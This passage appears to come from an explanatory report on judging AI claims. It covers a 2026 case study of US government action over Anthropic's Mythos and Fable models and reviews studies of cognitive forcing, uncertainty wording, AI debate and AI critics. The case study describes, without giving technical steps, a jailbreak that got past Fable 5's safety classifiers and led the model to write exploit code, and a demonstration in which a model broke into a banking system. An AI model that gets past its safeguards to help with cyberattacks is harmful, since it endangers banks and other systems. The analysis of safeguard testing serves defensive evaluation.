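Without such figures, a buyer can still work out how often a trial would have to prevent a failed purchase to be worth its cost. If a trial costs $50,000 and a failed purchase costs $3 million, roughly what Los Angeles paid for Ed, the trial saves money if it prevents a failure in more than one purchase in 60. This calculation ignores the good products that a trial would delay or lead the buyer to reject. It also assumes that the buyer can still decline the product, but Los Angeles tried Ed in a few schools only after signing the contract.

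## How have governments acted on AI claims they could not test?

A government that hears that a new AI model could help criminals break into banks may not have time for the kind of trial a hospital can usually run before buying from a supplier whose claims it doubts. It may have to decide within days, and waiting can do harm too. In 2026 the United States government acted twice over Anthropic's Mythos models. In April it warned the country's largest banks about them. In June it issued an order that led Anthropic to take them offline worldwide, then lifted it 18 days later.

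### The warning to the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not release it to the public, because it had found the model exceptionally good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

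On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (America's central bank), called in the heads of the biggest banks at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions. That week, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

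Neither institution that gave the warning seems to have had access to the model. The Treasury was seeking access a week after the warning, according to Semafor. The Fed was still asking for it on 15 July, according to a CNBC report that also appeared as ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to the programme. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate that the Fed did not decide who got access.

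Without the model, the Fed could not search its own systems for flaws with it or test Anthropic's claims. The lack of testing was easier to solve, because other parts of the government could do it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, was already using Mythos Preview by 19 April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* describes the agency as comparing the model with its existing tools and being impressed by its speed.

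Claims about software flaws are also unusually easy to check, like the marked route through a maze in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Anyone who finds a flaw can send the details to the software's makers, who can check whether it is real. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among those that confirmed the model's ability, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. A bank's chief executive can't read the code, but can ask whether the makers of the affected software have had to repair it.

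The warning also had a fairly small downside. If the attacks never came, the banks would have wasted some effort, but stronger defences would still protect them against human hackers. However, in May the Fed and another regulator paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks to give them time to prepare, according to *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The pause gives bank staff more time to repair the flaws they know about, but examiners may miss others. Even so, officials could justify telling banks to prepare without a precise measure of the model's ability.

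### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Security researchers call a way around such safeguards a jailbreak.

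Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), he also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

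At about 1 p.m. on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not settle the matter. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

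Accounts differ on how Amazon's finding reached the government. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else. In a Politico article, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person who said that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. The difference affects how much Amazon's finding proves. If officials had asked a dozen companies to look for weaknesses, they could expect at least one to find something, however good the safeguards were. Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect protection was probably impossible. A jailbreak was therefore to be expected, and the important question was how much harm this one allowed.

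### The case for the order

Officials believed that the bypass gave users access to dangerous abilities and that Anthropic had refused to deal with it. According to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when he refused (Fortune, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes an unnamed source who said the company had shown a "lack of seriousness". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

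An administration official also answered the objection that every AI model has jailbreaks, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in a weak model's safeguards matters little because an attacker gains little by exploiting it, but the same gap in Fable's safeguards could let an attacker use a much stronger model.

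Concern about China also contributed. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked access without any such threat. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might have tried to copy the model.

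Fear that the model would reach China was a reason to withdraw Mythos 5, whatever Amazon had found. The Amazon report doesn't explain that part of the order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and only trusted partners could use it. A way around Fable's safeguards gave those partners nothing important that they didn't already have. The order therefore can't be treated simply as a case of officials frightened by a demonstration.

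### The case against it

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique. According to the company, the demonstration had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one kind of forbidden task, from a universal one, which allows a wide range of them. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

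Anthropic's first statement left out that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), includes this and reports that all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

Anthropic and the administration could both have been right about the facts they stressed. If weaker models can produce the same results, those particular results gave attackers nothing new, but somebody might still have used the bypass to get something worse out of Fable. Suppose an official thought the bypass was equally likely to be narrow or broad enough to open up Mythos's exceptional abilities. Either kind could produce a list of simple flaws, so the list alone should leave the official at 50%.

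A report that shows nothing worse is also some evidence against a broad bypass. If researchers with a broad bypass would have shown an exceptional result 60% of the time, a report without one should lower the official's estimate that the bypass is broad from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or 29%. But careful researchers might stop and report a problem as soon as they found it. If they would have shown an exceptional result only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to 44%. Officials needed somebody to try the bypass on harder tasks.

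Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. She thought the researchers had got the kind of help that defenders need from AI. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in a favourable opinion, gave her the report, but she was judging the original document. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* relied on Anthropic's public statement for its account of the bypass. AI Village is a group of security specialists that helped draft an open letter against the order. It has run public tests of jailbreaks for years, so its paper is better evidence for the general point that no current model resists all of them.

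AI Village also argued that the order made people less safe, because programmers use these models to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. He took this as a reason to strengthen computer systems instead of policing one model, but an official could just as well have taken it as a reason to restrict the weaker model too.

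Lawyers objected to the legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nearly all foreigners. The letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

### Who had examined the evidence?

The NSA is the only technical agency that a good source says was involved in the decision before the order. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". The NSA had used Mythos for about two months, so it was well equipped to assess the findings. But this account comes from one anonymous official, who did not explain whether the NSA had tested the bypass itself or only read about it.

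The NSA may also have wanted export controls already. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan describe, it was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's release, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. The agency could have been right both about the controls and about the Amazon report being serious. But the experiments on the death penalty and abortion found that people are much less critical of technical evidence when it supports what they believe, so the NSA's agreement about the report is weaker evidence if it already wanted the order.

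The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such work. S&P Global's (2026) report of the exchange does not quote him as saying that CAISI had tested the bypass before the order. He confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

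Anthropic says it worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to attack Fable's safeguards before launch, as part of thousands of hours of testing. It also says CAISI later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. But CAISI's verdict is public only in Anthropic's words, and very strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

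### What the reversal shows

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Supporters of the order can argue that it worked, since Anthropic fixed the problem and got its models back. Critics can reply that the company might have fixed it without a worldwide shutdown. The reversal doesn't settle who is right, because the government ended the controls after the safeguards had changed and Anthropic had promised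 closer cooperation, including earlier access for government testers.

Personal hostility makes the episode still harder to interpret, because the same report might have led to a different decision if relations had been calmer. Anthropic and the administration had been in a bitter dispute over military use of Claude since early 2026. Officials told Axios that the company communicated badly, and one source suggested that a change of attitude might resolve the matter even if perfect protection was impossible.

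### What lawmakers saw and heard

In late June Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, described a closed demonstration of Mythos in which Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did both, then repaired the flaw. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he said, quoted in The News International's *It's scary* (2026).

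Garbarino did not say whether the system was a replica, how well defended it was or how many attempts Anthropic had made beforehand. The number of attempts matters less here than it would in a sales pitch, because an attacker can keep trying. The defences matter a great deal, because a model that can rob a small practice system with a planted flaw may fail against a real bank, whose staff would notice strange transfers and block them. It would also have helped to see an older model attempt the same task. If the older model had also succeeded, the demonstration would have been a reason to worry about banks but not about Mythos in particular.

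A frightening claim can also grow as people repeat it. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, published in SecurityWeek as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Intelligence agencies had run the model against their own systems as an exercise, and it had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time.

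Even the narrower account describes a remarkable ability, and independent testing supports it. Britain's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). That finding, the NSA's trials and the confirmations from software makers are much better evidence than the bank demonstration. Garbarino was probably right to be alarmed, although he could not have judged how alarmed to be from what he saw alone.

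He also said that "95% of my colleagues" did not understand what was going on in AI. Part of the problem was that Senate offices lacked access to advanced AI tools in September 2026. Ordinary access would not have let a senator's staff test Mythos's hacking ability, and experience corrected people's misjudgements only slowly in the laboratory experiments. But staff who use a model on their own work at least see some of its failures, which a prepared demonstration tends to leave out.

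### Warnings dismissed as marketing

Some politicians and experts have made the opposite mistake and assumed that a company's warning must be a sales pitch or a political manoeuvre. Their suspicion has a reasonable basis, because an AI company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more than they hurt the company itself. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. When it released the full model nine months later, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

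In October 2025 Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, meaning to shape the rules in its own favour. The following month, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were scaring the public with dubious studies.

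Critics of that report fairly complained that Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check. Five months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and government testers in two countries found the model's hacking ability exceptional. Anyone who had dismissed the report's general warning about AI and hacking because it came from Anthropic would have been badly prepared for 2026, though the test results don't prove every claim in the report.

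A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative without making the danger less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its maker would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it weren't. The warning then raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 14%. An official could reasonably give it little weight and look for better evidence, but would be wrong to put the chance of danger below 10% because the company was obviously after publicity.

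The June dispute also reversed the usual roles, with Sacks calling the jailbreak serious and Anthropic, which he had accused of spreading fear, arguing that it was minor. Anthropic had a commercial reason for each position, since it benefits when people think its models are powerful and its safeguards are strong. An official therefore could not have used its interests to decide which of its claims to believe. Testers found good support for the claim that its models are powerful, but less of the evidence on its safeguards is public.

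### When the method has to stay secret

Publishing the evidence for a warning can be dangerous. Suppose an AI company told a government that its unreleased model had found a mathematical weakness in the encryption that protects the internet. The company would have good reason to withhold the details, since criminals could use them, but the public would then be unable to test the claim.

The government could still check the claim. It could show the argument in confidence to cryptographers at its own cybersecurity agency and ask an allied country's agency to review it separately. A minister who can't follow the mathematics would have good reason to trust the agencies' verdict, because they have the expertise to judge the argument and nothing to sell. The company's interests would matter little, since anyone with the details and the training can check a mathematical argument.

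Officials could also act before experts had finished assessing the weakness. Newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers already exist, and many organisations plan to adopt them anyway. If the weakness did not affect those standards, switching early would be sensible even for an official who did not know how serious it was.

Cryptography also allows a test that lets the company keep its method secret. An agency can encrypt a message with a key that only it knows and ask the company to recover the text. Success would be hard to fake, but failure would prove less, since a real mathematical weakness may still take too much computing power to exploit. If the company said that nobody could exploit the weakness yet, expert review of its argument would be a better check.

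### What officials could have checked in June

About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the order, too little time for a full evaluation of Fable 5. Officials only needed to know how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic proposes scoring jailbreaks on much the same basis, by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they need and how easily others could discover them. The table applies these ideas to the facts of June.

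| Question | Who could have answered it on 12 June | Public answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Can weaker models produce the same results? | Any technical team with access to them | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Does the bypass open up abilities that only Mythos has? | NSA, CAISI or Amazon | No, according to Anthropic; no government test is public |
| How much skill does it take, and who else knows about it? | Amazon's researchers | None |
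| Did the other companies that called find the problem themselves? | Those companies | None |

There was certainly time for the first check, because Anthropic reported its own result on the evening of the order. Government testers could have repeated the check within hours using public models, without relying on the company's word.

Officials would have learned more from trying the bypass on hacking tasks that Mythos can do and weaker models can't. Testers could have picked five. If a broad bypass would work on half of such tasks, it would fail on all five only about 3% of the time. An official who started out thinking the bypass was 50% likely to be broad would have lowered that estimate to about 3% after five failures, while one success would have been strong grounds for the order. Choosing the right tasks takes expertise, but the NSA had been working with Mythos since April.

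Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted officials, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies were passing on Amazon's finding, or were worried about powerful models in general, their calls added little to Amazon's evidence. Finding out whether they had separate evidence required only a few phone calls.

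Officials who thought even a day was too long to wait could have ordered a short suspension of Fable 5 alone during testing. As an invented example, a suspension might cost Anthropic and its users $50 million a day, while a dangerous bypass would do $2 billion of damage a day. If there is a 5% chance that the bypass is dangerous, leaving the model online has an expected cost of $100 million a day, so officials should suspend it. If a day of testing lowers that chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to $20 million a day, and the model should go back online. With these figures, officials would have been right to suspend the model on Friday evening but should have restored it by the end of the weekend.

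## What helps a person judge AI claims and answers better?

People who can't test an AI system can still change how they judge its answers, for instance by forming their own opinion first or by listening to a critic. These methods may help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so that the additional answers they reject are mostly wrong. Or the methods may only make people more cautious, so that they reject more of both. Caution alone does more harm when the AI is usually right, because most of the additional answers people reject will be right.

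### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who sees an AI's answer first may only look for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing interrupts this by making people think about the problem before they can use the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. They looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others got the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

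| Share of people who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing, in which people don't see the AI's suggestions immediately, reduced overreliance. People followed 48% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when suggestions appeared immediately. But they still did much worse than people with no AI on the meals where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

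The table implies that, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing still made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since they rejected a much larger share of the wrong ones and only a slightly larger share of the right ones. But right suggestions were three times as common, so the added mistakes on them nearly cancelled the improvement on wrong ones. Cognitive forcing would be more useful where accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

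The three versions worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement is better than waiting. Participants found cognitive forcing more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add mental effort and reduce performance. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like the system less. If a hospital lets its staff choose the version they prefer, they may therefore catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

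Later results are mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who decided first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-person test in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

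A hospital director who can't read a chest scan can't record his own answer before seeing the AI's. Before a demonstration, he could instead write down what the product would have to do to justify its price and how likely he thinks it is to do that. This would make it harder to lower his standard afterwards, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Stating how sure the AI is

The words an AI uses to express doubt strongly affect whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 4% when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These differences are large, although each phrase probably received only about 25 judgements, since the percentages are multiples of four. Rejecting doubtful answers is sensible if the reader can look up the correct one.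 But if the reader can otherwise only guess between two options, rejecting doubtful answers that are right 60% of the time lowers accuracy on those questions from 60% to 50%.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted the method of an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The participants could search the web, and most also saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw the answers without any expression of doubt were right 63.9% of the time. When some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", accuracy rose to 72.8%. People without the AI did at least as well, at 74.2%.

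Caution alone does not explain the nine-point gain in accuracy. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, accepting fewer right and wrong answers equally would have left accuracy unchanged. People chose better which answers to reject, probably because some of them checked answers that expressed doubt. They reported searching the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt in the first person and 23% of those that did not.

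An AI's expressions of doubt can also make people reject correct answers. On questions that the AI had answered correctly, an impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but it seems like" lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. The first-person phrase "I'm not sure" lowered it less, from 92.2% to 89.2%, but it made people less willing to use the system again, which gives a supplier a reason to leave it out.

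More detail about uncertainty did not help in the newer experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people answers to medical questions, and half of the answers were again wrong. One group saw a confidence score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the doubtful words highlighted, and a fourth saw no scores. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%.

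Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Participants checked less when they saw the diagram, opening the AI's links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. One said the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. The confidence scores came from the model itself. Models often give their wrong answers scores that are too high, and a reader can't tell this from the score.

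### Simplifying the AI's signal

Less information can lead to better decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real past applications. Each specialist worked without AI, with an AI's percentage estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on time, and with a message showing only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold. The specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision.

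| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's percentage estimate | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 67% |

Approving every loan application would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. Suppose a specialist puts the chance of repayment at 40%, the AI puts it at 60%, and she gives her own estimate 60% of the weight. She arrives at 48% and denies the loan. If she learns only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and such estimates average 80%, she arrives at 56% and approves it.

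This remedy works by making people follow the AI more, not by teaching them to spot its errors. That helped here because the specialists' own readings added nothing to the AI's estimate. If the AI became unreliable for a new group of applicants, the simple message could lead specialists to accept more of its mistakes. The message also hides the difference between 51% and 99%, which would help specialists decide which applications to examine closely.

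The best threshold was 50% because both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it should approve only applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Setting the threshold is therefore part of the lending decision, and a bank should not leave it to the software's supplier. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment that adapts the signal to each underwriter's past decisions. Using a model of the first experiment's data, they predicted that personal thresholds would raise accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

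### Leaving out the reasons

In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4's written reasons made evaluators follow its recommendations more without improving their selections. However, research on lending suggests that showing only the recommendation, though easy, is not the right remedy.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. These evaluators did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than the others, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. Their overrides helped most when a recommendation's factors seemed to contradict one another. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions. Lu gives no figures for these effects.

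An experiment at a large Asian microloan company supports the idea that reasons help people who have something to compare them with. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that approval decisions improved when evaluators had both a lot of information and the algorithm's explanations. The MIT Solve evaluators also had the applications, but they had little time to read them and often no way to check GPT-4's objections. Withholding reasons therefore makes most sense when readers have no time or means to check them, though it also prevents anyone from noticing when a recommendation rests on an absurd reason.

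A system can also give evidence for and against each option without recommending one, and leave the decision to the person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this approach, which is called evaluative AI. It avoids giving people a recommendation to defend, but they lose useful advice if the AI is much better at the task than they are.

### Hearing the other side

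In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can expose its weaknesses. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people who judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

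Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Much of the benefit came from helping judges keep answers that were already right. Among judges with mainstream views, a right answer became wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptical judges ended 4.7 percentage points more accurate with debate than with the adviser, but this difference could be due to chance.

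A reliable adviser can still help more than a debate. The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth, and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people always responded this way, they would judge more accurately with an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time than with a debate. Debate gives the wrong side a capable advocate, which does more harm than good when the adviser is seldom wrong. Debate is more useful when the adviser is a supplier, who will argue for a purchase whether or not the product is good.

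Debates between newer AI models have also helped non-experts judge more accurately, but not by enough to make their judgements reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

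The improvement is statistically significant, but judges who had heard a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The percentages suggest that about 90 people judged these debates and 80 consulted the adviser, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. Highly confident judges were right more often but were still overconfident. When Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who later discussed the debates in groups, those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

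In earlier experiments, according to Carro and colleagues, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had a source text that the judge could not see. When the debaters lacked this advantage, judges who heard debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. Short debates about long reading passages also failed to help. A director who wants someone to argue against a sales presentation should therefore look for a person with facts that the supplier left out, such as staff at a hospital that tried the product and stopped using it. A colleague who plays the sceptic without such facts may only add doubt.

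### Talking it over or voting

The executives who discussed Nvidia's share price with peers became more cautious, but that experiment couldn't show whether discussion helps people tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Carro and colleagues tested this more directly by having small groups of judges talk for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator after a debate. The judges' accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterwards.

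Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups would have done by voting without discussion. A majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. The individual judges behind those votes were right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate. Separate votes are still a sensible precaution because they take almost no effort and show how far people disagreed before a senior colleague spoke. However, they can't correct a mistake that most voters share.

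### AI critics

The researchers who studied how GPT-4 answered the consultants' challenges want companies to use "judge agents", which Walsh describes as language models that criticise another AI's output and raise counterarguments. These agents could examine far more answers than employees can, but the study did not test them.

A critic's value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose that 10 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong, and that a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It catches eight errors and raises nine false alarms. If the critic shares half of the AI's errors, it misses those five and catches only four of the other five, with the same nine false alarms. The reader then has 13 objections to settle, most of them mistaken, and six errors remain among the answers that seem to have passed the check.

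The experiments on debate give some reason to doubt AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the debates to weaker AI models instead of people, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 78.9% could be chance, but the small model Gemma-3-4B clearly got worse, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A critic as capable as the system it examines might do better, but another copy of the same model is also likely to share more of its errors.

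Combining different models in a panel of AI judges may help. In another test, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either true or false beliefs about a subject and then let them discuss a debate. The accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from several models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. When panels of three copies had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly because judges in the minority gave in even when they were right.

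An AI critic is most useful when a person can check its objections. For example, a critic that looked up every reference in Deloitte's report could have pointed out that a court order had no paragraph 25, and an official could have confirmed this in a minute. If a critic objects that a supplier's forecast is too optimistic, the official has another opinion to weigh but no better way to weigh it. A critic told to always find fault will also object to good answers, so an objection alone is not evidence of an error.

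### Training and warnings

A general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can't help readers tell them apart unless it prompts them to check. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots all carry such warnings. They also cite an experiment in which statements about a model's limitations reduced overtrust. But if a system is usually right, heeding a general warning may do more harm than ignoring it.

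Checking answers also takes skill. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reported carefully verifying answers on the web and being very confident in the results, but was right only half the time, no better than chance.

Dreyfuss and Hoong review research on reducing bias and conclude that training mostly fails unless it is very extensive, and that any benefit tends not to carry over to other subjects. In their own experiment, the loan specialists practised on ten applications, learned how well they had done, and read about the AI's accuracy and how to interpret its estimates. When they then saw those estimates, their share of correct decisions was still 12 percentage points lower than if they had always followed the AI.

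A little instruction could make people worse at judging AI answers by raising their confidence more than their skill. This might explain why the consultants who had a short training session on GPT-4 did worse on the misleading task than those who used it without training, though the gap may be due to chance.

Walsh passes on advice to train employees to recognise an AI's persuasive tactics and to ask it for neutral, academic answers. But correct answers can come with flattery and statistics, so spotting a tactic does not show that an answer is wrong. Asking for a neutral style could also backfire because, in an experiment by Fan and colleagues, people trusted neutral explanations more. The same advice includes checking facts outside the chat, which is more promising because it brings in evidence the AI did not write.

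Training would be more likely to work if it let people practise on the AI's actual mistakes and told them the right answer each time. The studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed also offer tentative evidence that such feedback helps. A hospital could have its radiologists work through old scans with known diagnoses, including some that the software misread. The training has worked if they then accept fewer of the software's wrong readings and just as many of its right ones. If they accept fewer of both, it has mainly made them suspicious of the software.

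## What evidence should be required before AI is approved?

A hospital director can write down her expectations, listen to a critic and collect separate votes from colleagues, but she still won't know how often the software misses tumours if nobody has measured it. Other safeguards deal with this by changing the evidence or the people who produce it.

Advice to buyers often leaves the supplier in charge of the evidence. In *Detecting AI Vaporware*, a guide from the California Institute of Technology's executive education centre, Beaudoin and Krause (2025) call a demonstration the first tangible step and suggest asking who built it, whether it is live, and what AI work the supplier did before ChatGPT appeared. These questions can expose an empty product, but none of the guide's nine headings covers how often the product fails or how it performs on the buyer's own cases.

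### An acceptance test, step by step

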